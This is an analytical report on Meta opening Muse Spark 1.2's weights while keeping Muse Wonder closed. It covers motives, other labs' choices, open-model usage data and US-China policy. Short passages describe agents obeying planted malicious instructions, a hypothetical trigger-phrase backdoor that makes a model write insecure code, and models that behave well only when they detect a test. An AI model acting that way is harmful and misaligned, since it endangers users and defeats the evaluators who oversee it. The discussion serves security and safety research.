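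Scores are harder to compare because the Intelligence Index changed a lot in the fall. On version 4.3, the open model had 39 points and the closed 1.2 had about 40. On version 5, Muse Wonder has 44 points. No model that people could download at the time, including Muse Spark Open, had more than 32, so Muse Spark Open is at least 12 points behind Wonder. Amazon's tests suggest its real score on version 5 is 27 or 28, which would make the gap 16 or 17 points.

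The gap between Meta's open model and Wonder, its best, is large. On the same version, Wonder trails OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, one of its main rivals, by a smaller margin of 11 points. When Wonder came out, Lambert rated it more favorably, placing it behind only Claude Opus 5.5 on traditional benchmarks and level with the best models from OpenAI and Google.

### Reasons for opening one model and closing another

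Meta made two decisions, and most of the possible reasons explain only one of them.

| Possible reason | What it could explain | Who gives it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Closing Wonder | Meta |
| Revenue from the best model | Closing Wonder | Mostly outsiders |
| Developers who pay later | Opening 1.2 | Wang, briefly |
| Pressure on rivals' prices | Opening 1.2 | Outsiders |
| Customers who want control | Opening 1.2 | Meta and outsiders |
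| Lighter duties under EU law | Opening 1.2 | Outsiders |

Meta also gives a reason of principle. In its launch post, it writes that "we want everyone to have access to the best models", although it doesn't consider 1.2 its best, and that open weights are part of how it brings "the benefits of personal superintelligence to everyone". This could explain why Meta opened 1.2, but it would be an even better reason to open Wonder, so something else must have outweighed it in Wonder's case.

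### Safety

Safety is the reason Meta has given most consistently. It was in the July 2025 letter, and in May 2026 Wang said the first Muse Spark was unsuitable for open release. The reasoning is sound, if incomplete, since Meta can't filter or recall a downloaded copy. A few months' delay also lets Meta see how people misuse a model before irreversibly releasing its weights.

Three facts suggest that safety isn't the whole explanation. One is that Meta opened Muse Spark 1.2 but not 1.3, although both have the same base model. Most of a model's knowledge of a subject like biology comes from its base, so the two probably contain much the same dangerous knowledge. Meta could still have a safety reason for keeping 1.3 closed, because 1.3 had more training as an agent, which may make it better at cyberattacks. Meta did hold back 1.3's highest reasoning setting for further safety tests.

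Another is Muse Ember, which scores 36 on version 5 of the index, eight points below Wonder and one below 1.3. Meta has kept it closed even though a policy of keeping the most powerful models closed doesn't cover it.

The last is Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores 46 on version 5, against 44 for Wonder. The two-point lead could easily be chance, but anyone can now download a model about as capable as the one Meta is holding back. If Meta opened Muse Spark 1.2 partly because similar models were already public, the same argument now applies to Wonder, unless Wonder is unusually good at something dangerous that the index doesn't test. Meta's silence doesn't tell us much yet, since 1.2 became downloadable ten weeks after it launched as a product. If Wonder is still closed next summer, safety will be a much less convincing explanation.

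Wang also gave "capabilities" as a reason. This could mean that a more capable model can do more harm, which would add little to "safety", or that it is worth more money. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) gives the reasons as "security and performance", which leaves both readings possible.

### Revenue from the best model

Zuckerberg's 2024 argument depended on Meta not selling access to its models. Meta began selling access in July 2026, when it opened its API. It now earns money from Wonder through the API and Muse Code, and *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* says that subscribers will also be the first to get the model in Muse, Meta's personal agent. If Meta published Wonder's weights, other hosts could sell the same model more cheaply, and a competitor could build its own assistant on it.

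An older model is much cheaper to give away. Suppose Meta sells $1 million of access to 1.2 each month and $10 million of access to Wonder, and that publishing a model's weights moves half of its sales to other hosts. Opening 1.2 would cost Meta $500,000 a month, while opening Wonder would cost $5 million. The loss on 1.2 would also shrink by itself as customers moved to newer models. (These figures are invented, because Meta hasn't published its sales by model.)

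Meta hasn't given revenue as a reason, but outsiders have. The Nightly describes the change of course since 2025 as a move to models that Meta "could keep proprietary and charge users for access". The consultant Jeremy Daly, in *The Future is for Everyone Meta*, calls the August essay "a capital expenditure plan in search of a philosophy", meaning that Meta has spent huge sums on data centers and needs a story to justify them. Investors seem to like the closed model. Meta's shares rose about 4 percent on the afternoon of the Wonder launch, according to AsiaOne's *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models to challenge Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), though one afternoon's trading is weak evidence.

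The main problem with revenue as an explanation is that Meta still earns nearly all its money from advertising, and even $5 million a month would hardly show up in its accounts. Revenue is a more plausible motive if Meta expects model sales to become a large business, as the care it has put into the API, Muse Code and its subscriptions suggests. A revenue motive also explains Muse Ember, which a safety motive does not.

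### Developers who pay later

Wang has said he expects users to "ramp up and scale up", presumably meaning that developers who start with the free weights will later need a stronger model and pay Meta for it.

In the invented figures above, Meta loses $500,000 on 1.2. If 10,000 developers build on the open model and those who upgrade spend $1,000 a month each, 500 of the 10,000, or 5 percent, would have to upgrade to make up that loss. That may be possible, but the 500 must be developers who wouldn't have bought Wonder otherwise, and some of the 10,000 would have.

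Developers can also leave easily. Most hosts use similar APIs, so switching from Muse Spark Open to Wonder may take a few changed lines of code, about as many as switching to Claude. Meta has some advantage, because instructions that work well with one Muse model will probably work with the next, and developers who liked the open model may try Meta's paid one first. Nobody has published figures on how many users of the open model go on to pay, so for now this reason rests on Wang's remark and common sense.

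Meta also benefits less directly, through goodwill from developers. In July, three months before the release, Osmani recommended nearly this approach in *Notes on Meta's Muse Spark 1.1*, writing that even "a slightly-behind open release alongside the closed flagship" would greatly improve Meta's standing with developers. *Life After Llama* had called the closed launch in April a significant loss for them. Meta wants to hire some of these developers and sell to others, so their opinion is probably worth a few lost sales.

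### Rivals' prices

A company benefits when the things its competitors sell become cheap. If any host can offer a good model, hosts compete until the price is close to the cost of running it, which makes it harder for OpenAI and Anthropic to charge much more. Lower prices would hurt Meta less because it has advertising revenue.

Meta has tried to push prices down. When it launched the closed Muse Spark 1.1, Zuckerberg promised "aggressive pricing" compared with OpenAI and Anthropic, Weiss reported. Muse Ember, also closed, costs $0.14 per index task and outscores Muse Spark Open, so it probably puts more pressure on rivals than the open model does. Chinese open-weight models had lowered prices before Meta's open model arrived. Osmani quotes one commenter who took Meta's low prices in July as a sign that the big labs were under pressure from GLM 5.2.

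Meta's license also works against this motive. Large hosts need a separate agreement with Meta, and if that agreement gives Meta a share of their revenue, they have to charge more. A company that mainly wanted to drive prices down would have used Apache 2.0, as Meta did for Glimmer. So lowering prices was probably a minor reason at most.

### Customers who want control

Some customers can't use hosted models for privacy reasons, and others don't want a supplier to be able to change the model they depend on. Lambert writes that "countless enterprises are looking to own their intelligence". Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* gives this demand as one cause of Meta's return to open weights, along with the rising cost of running AI. Mousicos (2026), in *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open, and Challenges China*, expects more businesses to choose open-weight models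 for security as these models approach the performance of closed ones.

Meta says something similar in its launch post, where it speaks of "the freedom to run advanced models wherever, including at home".

This is a good reason to publish an older model, because these customers would not have bought Wonder. A hospital that has to keep patient records on its own computers can't use Meta's API, so Meta loses nothing when the hospital downloads the weights. The hospital's staff may learn to work with Muse, and its software supplier may buy Wonder for other clients. An older model is also less of a drawback here than elsewhere, because the hospital would have to test any model for months before using it and would be behind the frontier anyway.

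### The EU exemption

Constantin notes that Meta's split between open and closed models fits the open-source exemption in the EU AI Act, and Kitson presents the release as a way to use that exemption. But Muse Spark Open almost certainly doesn't qualify, and Meta's lawyers must know this. The exemption is a more plausible motive for Glimmer, which is small and has a standard open-source license.

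### The case against opening only older models

Meta argues that open weights help safety research across the field. Critics can answer that this research is most urgent for the strongest models, which Meta withholds. Suppose a university team wants to know whether a model behaves well only when it detects a test. The team can study the internals of Muse Spark Open, but only the API output of Wonder.

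Meta could reply that methods carry over from one model to the next. A way to detect test awareness in an 816-billion-parameter model is much more likely to work on Wonder than one developed on the small models that universities usually study. That is a fair point, but what researchers find in one model may not be true of another. Meta says Wonder's larger base model makes it better at unfamiliar tasks, and a difference like that could also affect unwanted behavior.

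As a compromise, Meta could let selected researchers study Wonder's internals on Meta's own machines. Meta would keep control of the weights and lose no sales, but the researchers would depend on its permission and might be reluctant to publish findings that embarrassed the company.

A different complaint is that nobody can rely on Meta to keep doing this. The technology writer M.G. Siegler describes open models as "a game they'll say they never left, but they really did". In April 2025 Meta previewed Behemoth, a Llama 4 model with about two trillion parameters, and then never released it. A year later it closed its main line of models. The "few weeks" it promised in August turned into more than nine, and the license that came with the weights wasn't the open-source one that Axios had reported in April. (Glimmer does have such a license. Constantin says that Meta distilled it from Muse Spark,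 which means training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, so it might count as the promised version.)

Meta did keep its main promise, however, and a delay of a month or two is common in this industry. It also can't take back what it has published, so a developer who builds on Muse Spark Open will still have the file if Meta closes everything again next year. But if there is no open successor, the developer's product would fall behind and have to move to another company's model. Meta hasn't promised to open 1.3 or Wonder, and Wang's "generally" leaves it free to decide case by case. Depending on features that only Muse has is therefore risky for anyone who needs a steady supply of open models.

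### Open and closed models at other companies

The Oman Observer divides the industry into companies that back open models, including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and Google, and companies that want restrictions, namely OpenAI and Anthropic. The division is less clear in practice because most large developers do some of both.

Google keeps Gemini closed and publishes a separate family, Gemma, that uses some of the same research. The first Gemma models came out in February 2024. The largest Gemma 3 model, from March 2025, has 27 billion parameters, and Muse Spark Open has 30 times as many. Google loses few sales this way, because a model that fits on one graphics card rarely competes with Gemini for difficult work, but it also gives people much less than Meta did.

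OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and a smaller model on 5 August 2025, two days before it launched the much stronger GPT-5. The larger one has 117 billion parameters and an Apache 2.0 license. OpenAI said that it nearly matched o4-mini, a closed model from April, on reasoning tests. That puts it 111 days behind o4-mini. The same kind of count gives 71 days for Muse Spark Open. But OpenAI trained gpt-oss specifically for open release rather than giving away a model it had been selling.

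xAI, Elon Musk's company, has done something closer to what Meta did. In August 2025 it published the weights of Grok 2.5, which Musk described as its best model of the year before. By then xAI was selling Grok 4. Waiting that long protects sales better than Meta's ten weeks, but few people want to build on a model two generations old.

Alibaba released the weights of Qwen3.8 but not those of Qwen4-Max, which it launched in mid-November, as Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). It also kept Qwen3-Max closed in 2025. Alibaba can earn money from open models by renting out cloud servers to run them, and from closed models by charging for access. Its choice suggests that Meta's reasons aren't specific to Meta or to the United States.

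Anthropic hasn't published the weights of any Claude model. Siegler reports that the company accepts open models to some extent but worries about what would happen if the most capable models were open-weight too. Many people think Anthropic is protecting its business, while others think it means what it says. Outsiders are now similarly divided over Meta's motives. The two companies' policies on releasing the weights of their best models are closer than Zuckerberg's essay suggests.

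Unlike Meta, Moonshot publishes the weights of its strongest model. It released those of Kimi K3.1 Pro 12 days after launch, even though it can't fall back on advertising if other hosts undercut it. A company evidently doesn't need Meta's wealth to give away its strongest model.

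## Usage data and government policy in the US–China open-weight competition

By the time Meta released Muse Spark Open, Chinese open-weight models led American ones on most public measures of use. These measures are all rough, because anyone can run downloaded weights without telling the developer. The news agency AFP presented the release as a challenge to the Chinese models.

### Downloads and derived models on Hugging Face

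At the end of 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had up to 60 percent of all downloads on Hugging Face, according to The Decoder. Chinese models passed American ones in total downloads around August 2025, and by March 2026 they were more than 400 million ahead. Three counts by country all put China first, but by very different margins:

| Period | China | US | Chinese downloads per 100 American |
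|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 to August 2025 | 17.1% | 15.8% | 108 |
| February 2025 to February 2026 | 41% | 36.5% | 112 |
| 2025, models in their first year | 44.2% | 27.9% | 158 |

The first row comes from a Stanford analysis reported by The Decoder. The second row uses Hugging Face's data, as summarized in daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race*. The third row, also from The Decoder, leaves out older models, many of which are American.

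Hugging Face (2026) says in its spring report that about half of all downloads are of models from individuals and scattered groups with no clear country. The 41 percent can't be a share of all downloads, because China and the US together would then make up 77.5 percent, so it presumably excludes those models. Many of them are probably modified versions of Qwen or Llama, so both countries have more influence than the first row suggests.

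Downloads are also a poor measure of use. Hugging Face counts a download whenever a program requests certain files, so a company that runs 50 automatic tests a day and fetches the model each time adds 18,250 downloads a year. But a hosting company can download Muse Spark Open once and serve a million people. The count also excludes copies from cloud catalogs and from ModelScope, Alibaba's equivalent of Hugging Face, which many developers in China use.

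The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) reports that models with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83 percent of all downloads to date, and that no model from 2026 was in the top 25 by August. Many of the small models do routine jobs such as sorting text or helping a search engine find similar documents. A country could therefore lead in downloads without having a model that competes with Kimi K3 or Muse Spark Open.

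Derivative models are better evidence that people are building something. In September 2025, 63 percent of new fine-tuned models on Hugging Face were based on Chinese models, according to The Decoder. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission on China, reports that Qwen alone had over 100,000 derivatives by March 2026. But anyone can upload a derivative that nobody else uses. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* therefore counts only derivatives with more than five downloads, and still shows Qwen's share growing throughout 2025.

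Companies usually keep their fine-tuned models private, so neither count includes them, though they may account for most of the use. Fireworks, one of Muse Spark Open's hosts, says it processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day for customers' customized models, according to *How big is the open model economy today?* (Lambert, 2026). Lambert calls all the available measurements of open-model adoption "incredibly imprecise".

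### Token shares on OpenRouter

OpenRouter publishes how many tokens each model processes on its service. These counts reflect actual use more closely than downloads do, because someone has sent each request and usually paid for it.

Chinese models passed American ones in token usage on OpenRouter in February 2026, according to CGTN's *Chinese AI models overtake U.S. rivals in global token usage* (2026). In the week they did so, the leading model, M2.5 from the Chinese company MiniMax, processed about 1.7 trillion tokens, against 997 billion for Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. CGTN is Chinese state television, but the figures are OpenRouter's, and American sources agree on the trend. CodeSOTA's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) put the Chinese share at 52 percent of the nine largest developers' tokens in April, up from 15 percent a year earlier. By July, Chinese models processed about 60 percent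 of the tokens US companies used on the service, according to eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026), citing Bloomberg. Asplund's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* dates most of the rise to after March, which is hard to reconcile with the February and April figures.

The 60 percent covers use through OpenRouter, not all American business use. Large companies often buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, and people who go to OpenRouter tend to be looking for something cheaper. TBPN Digest's *Chinese open-source models dominate OpenRouter charts* (2026) says the service carries only 1 to 2 percent of the world's tokens. That figure is rough and comes from a podcast summary, but it is plausible, since Fireworks' customized models alone process 165 times as many tokens per week as M2.5 did on OpenRouter.

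Shares of tokens also differ greatly from shares of spending. Anthropic has about 12 percent of OpenRouter's tokens but roughly half of the spending, according to Fortune (2026), so its average token costs about seven times as much as everyone else's. *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026) warns that the US strategy of building expensive frontier models could be losing ground to cheaper open models. That is true of token volume, but the spending figures suggest that customers still pay a lot for the best closed models.

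The share of OpenRouter's volume going to developers outside China fell from 85 to 48 percent in the year to April, but that doesn't mean they lost customers. Total volume grew 11-fold over the same period, so their own volume grew about sixfold.

### How much people use Muse Spark Open

Meta and the companies that host Muse Spark Open don't appear to have published any usage figures for it, and most analyses of open models cover periods before its release. Public information shows little more than the model's availability. Unsloth's converted copy had seven likes on Hugging Face when it was new.

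Muse Spark Open is too big for most people's computers, so it will have far fewer downloads and derivatives than a small Qwen model, however good it is. Comparing it with GLM 5.3 or Kimi K3 on the same host would make more sense. Token counts would still be slightly unfair to Meta, because its model wrote about half as many tokens as GLM 5.3 in Artificial Analysis' tests. If both models did the same amount of work, GLM would appear to be used about twice as much.

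According to Lambert, Western open-weight models get far more adoption than Chinese ones of similar size and performance, even though the Chinese ones usually come out first, which is a reason to expect strong demand for Muse Spark Open. Two days after its release, Lambert expected "many, many people" to build on it through hosting companies, but the model has since had stronger American competition.

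### Why governments care whose models people use

Congress worries mainly about dependence on Chinese models. A joint congressional report that the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published on 20 November compares these models with network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned in 2012 that the equipment threatened American networks, but small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was affordable and it worked. Removing it later cost taxpayers billions of dollars.

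The comparison is partly fair. The committee found that Chinese models are already in wide use across the economy and that much of this use is hard to track. A hospital may well be running one without knowing it, because its software supplier chose the model. But a model is much easier to replace than a cell tower. Many customers of a hosting company can switch quickly, though a business that has fine-tuned a model would have to repeat the training. Nobody in China can switch off weights that an American company has already downloaded, so the company would lose access only to the next version.

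Amazon's chief executive told investors that customers worry about long-term dependence on China and want a good open model they can control, according to Lambert (2026) in *Podcast #21*. Amazon was about to release such a model, so it had a reason to stress the point.

Security is the concern with the most test results. In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body within the federal standards agency NIST, reported that DeepSeek models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption (NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*). Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. This puts users at risk wherever the model runs. The privacy risk depends on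 where it runs, because DeepSeek's own app sends user data to China, while running the weights at home sends nothing.

CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, tested Kimi K3 for the opposite danger, that it might help attackers. They published their results on 23 July, a week after the model came out, in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test, ExploitBench, measures how well a model can write a complete attack using a known software flaw. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, compared with an average of 76.2 percent for the top US models, according to Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). It did better than GLM 5.2, the strongest Z.ai model at the time. NIST adds that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of the tasks. It was therefore less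 likely to refuse than the best American models, and anyone running their own copy doesn't have to get past a company's filters.

The House Homeland Security Committee also warns that Chinese models can behave differently in ways that ordinary tests may not detect. In principle, a developer could train a model to write insecure code only when a prompt contains a certain phrase, and testers who didn't know the phrase would probably miss it. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike found something similar in DeepSeek-R1, which wrote code with serious flaws up to 50 percent more often when the prompt mentioned topics politically sensitive in China. CrowdStrike thought this was more likely a side effect of training than a deliberate trap. The committee has a classified annex, so outsiders can't judge all of its evidence. An official in India or Brazil could raise the same worry about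 Muse Spark Open.

Built-in political positions are easier to measure. NIST found that Kimi K2 Thinking, an older Moonshot model, matched about 26 percent of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when answering in Chinese, 7 percent in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. This matters far more for a Chinese-language news service than for an American programmer. Open weights let people train such positions out, as Perplexity did with DeepSeek's R1.

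The evidence on standards is weaker. Luong describes a loop in which wide adoption of Chinese models leads to improvements and then to more adoption. If most developers learn on Qwen, their tools will work best with Qwen, and their next project will probably use it too. But so far the shared formats are largely American. Anthropic created the MCP standard for tools, and hosts of Chinese models often copy the design of OpenAI's API. NVIDIA also still dominates the chip market.

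CAISI's results call for some caution because it is an American agency evaluating its country's competitors. Its work with the British institute raises less concern about bias, and researchers anywhere can repeat most of its tests because the models are public.

### American policy on open weights

The US government officially supports open-weight models. In the AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration wrote that they could become global standards in some areas and therefore have "geostrategic value". It left the choice between open and closed to developers, but promised a supportive environment for open models, including better access to computing power for startups and universities. It also told CAISI to test Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Chinese Communist Party positions.

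The plan doesn't settle what to do about Chinese open models, and the administration spent much of 2026 arguing about it:

- In June, a panel of several agencies had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to them. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*.
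- On 20 July, four days after Kimi K3 came out, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that the model had revived earlier attempts inside the government at de facto bans.
- On 21 July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions, as SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026) records.
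- By 24 July, the White House was defending open-weight models in general while accusing Moonshot of copying from Anthropic (Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026)).
- In August, the administration finished a voluntary framework for testing models before release. It contains a statement that nothing in it restricts open models once they are out. Limits on Chinese models were still under negotiation separately, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

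Mozilla wrote in September that Washington had "debated a ban and declined it". As of mid-October, the US government had not added any Chinese model maker to the Entity List over distillation. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) describes narrower measures instead, such as bans on government purchases and support for American open models.

Much of the industry opposed a ban. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, defended open models in his first post on X (The Decoder), and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Fortune (2026) that he didn't support a ban. NVIDIA has an obvious interest in open models because it sells chips to anyone who runs them. Brockman's answer is more surprising because a ban would have helped OpenAI's sales.

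Americans already have Kimi K3's files, so a ban would stop law-abiding companies from using the model, including for defense against hackers, but would not stop criminals. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that controls can still work at certain chokepoints, though not on weights that are already public. The most obvious chokepoint is computing power. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), the administration restricted remote access to advanced American chips in November. This should make it harder for Chinese companies to train models on rented machines abroad.

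In their November report, the House investigators put building an American alternative to Chinese models first among their recommendations, ahead of finding out which Chinese models are in use and where. None of this restricts Muse Spark Open, and a policy of promoting American open models favors it.

### The dispute over distillation

To distill a model, a developer sends it many questions, saves the answers and trains another model on them. Answers that include the reasoning are the most valuable, because the new model can learn the method as well as the result. At $25 per million tokens, a million answers of 2,000 tokens each would cost $50,000, a tiny fraction of what it costs to train a large model.

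Companies routinely distill their own models, but the dispute is over distilling models that belong to others. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of exploiting American models (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*). In October Anthropic reported industrial-scale attempts to distill Claude. Zhou describes two of its countermeasures: Anthropic stopped users from editing conversation history in ways that draw out the model's reasoning, and it separated its models more strictly from one another.

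The House Homeland Security Committee goes further and finds that much of China's "apparent progress" rests on capabilities taken from American models. This is harder to establish than the attempts themselves, because Anthropic can see suspicious requests on its own servers but not how much they improved a Chinese company's model. Copying alone wouldn't explain why Kimi K3.1 Pro beat every closed model on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Distillation more likely saves Chinese companies time and money early in post-training, and they then build on the results with their own work. The committee also finds that American firms help supply the data that trains Chinese models, so some of the transfer is ordinary trade.

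Meta has distanced itself from the campaign against distillation. OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied the US government for help against large-scale distillation or Chinese open-weight models, according to Ars Technica, and Zuckerberg wanted his August essay to set Meta apart from them. This position suited Meta, which was about to publish its own weights. Anyone with a copy of Muse Spark Open can collect its answers without an account and record the probability it gives to every possible next token. These probabilities are better training material than text alone.

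The Muse Model License still applies conditions to the model's outputs, so Meta also objects to some kinds of distillation, at least on paper. Meta now sells Wonder too, which competitors could distill in the same way as Claude. If Wonder becomes an important source of income, Meta may find Anthropic's position more attractive.

### China's draft export controls

China has released many open models, but its government has started to claim more control over them. On 16 October 2026, the day after Meta's release, the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or APIs. It would exempt technology already public through open-source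 releases or papers, and simplify licensing for open-source exports. The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

The exemption protects people who already use Kimi K3, GLM 5.3 or Qwen3.8. It is less clear how it applies to future models, whose weights aren't public until release. Even with simpler licensing, a developer might need permission before publishing a model that falls under one of the 23 headings. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, reported that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

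The draft evidently didn't stop open releases, since Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, less than three weeks later. But the draft gives some support to the argument about dependence, because a foreign business that plans to move from one Chinese open model to the next may now need Beijing's consent as well as the developer's. It is also hard to reconcile with the House committee's view that open weights are a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent, because a government that wanted only to spread its models would have little reason to add a licensing step. Beijing probably wants both influence abroad and a way to hold back anything it considers sensitive.

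### Whether the release restored an American alternative

The case that Muse Spark Open mattered is strongest if one looks at what American companies could download before it. Lambert wrote that the best American open models had been "largely irrelevant" to customers who needed top performance, and that the releases that week made them "behind but relevant". Many customers don't need the best model. A defense supplier whose clients forbid Chinese software might have had to choose between Inkling and a closed model, and a 13-point improvement on Inkling is large. (If the supplier's own work is military, Meta's license rules the model out.)

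The opposite view is that one restricted model behind the Chinese leaders changes little. Six Chinese models scored higher at the time, and the license gives hosts and cautious legal departments a reason to choose another model. The objection to the license has weakened because Chinese companies are adding conditions too. Kimi K3 has a similar $20 million threshold for hosting companies, according to Lambert (2026) in *Open Language Models*. The House committee's finding that the United States lacks a competitive open-weight alternative is more awkward for Meta. It came out five weeks after the release, though the investigators may have done most of their work before the model was released.

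The second view is more accurate for Muse Spark Open on its own. There is no public evidence that it moved customers away from Chinese models, and it was the best American open model for less than seven weeks. But it was one of several American open models released around that time. Thinking Machines announced Inkling 2 Small on 5 November, and Amazon's Ergo and NVIDIA's Nemotron 4 Super followed on 1 December. Lambert puts Inkling 2 Small at about the level of GLM 5.3, and Ergo above that level but below Kimi K3.1 Pro. An American company that wants to avoid Chinese models now has several reasonable choices.

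Meta can't take much credit for the later models, since Amazon and NVIDIA must have started work on theirs long before October. All three companies were responding to the same demand. Lambert's cohost, Florian Brand, noted that Amazon's Ergo surprised everyone because the company had shut its main AI research group in July. Like Muse Spark Open, Ergo has a revenue-sharing license and an acceptable use policy, so this kind of license may be becoming the American norm.

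### Why "race" is only partly the right word

Politicians and journalists usually call this competition a race between the United States and China. Some of the evidence fits that description. Companies in both countries try to release better models sooner, Lambert measures their distance from the frontier in days, and officials in Washington treat a Chinese lead as a loss for the United States.

Unlike a race, however, this competition has no set end and can have more than one winner. A business can use Claude for difficult work and GLM 5.3 where low cost matters more, and OpenRouter exists largely to make that easy. The two sides also build on each other's work. American startups fine-tune Qwen, Chinese companies train models using NVIDIA chips and, it seems, Claude's answers, and each side can get the other's published weights within hours. Moonshot's engineers can study any useful idea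 in Muse Spark Open as easily as Amazon's can.

Companies also compete within each country. Ergo and Inkling 2 Small drew attention from Meta's model more directly than from Kimi, because they appeal to the same customers as Meta's model, those who want open weights but not Chinese ones. For a developer in Kenya or Indonesia with no stake in which country leads, the competition has mainly meant a larger choice of good models at lower prices.
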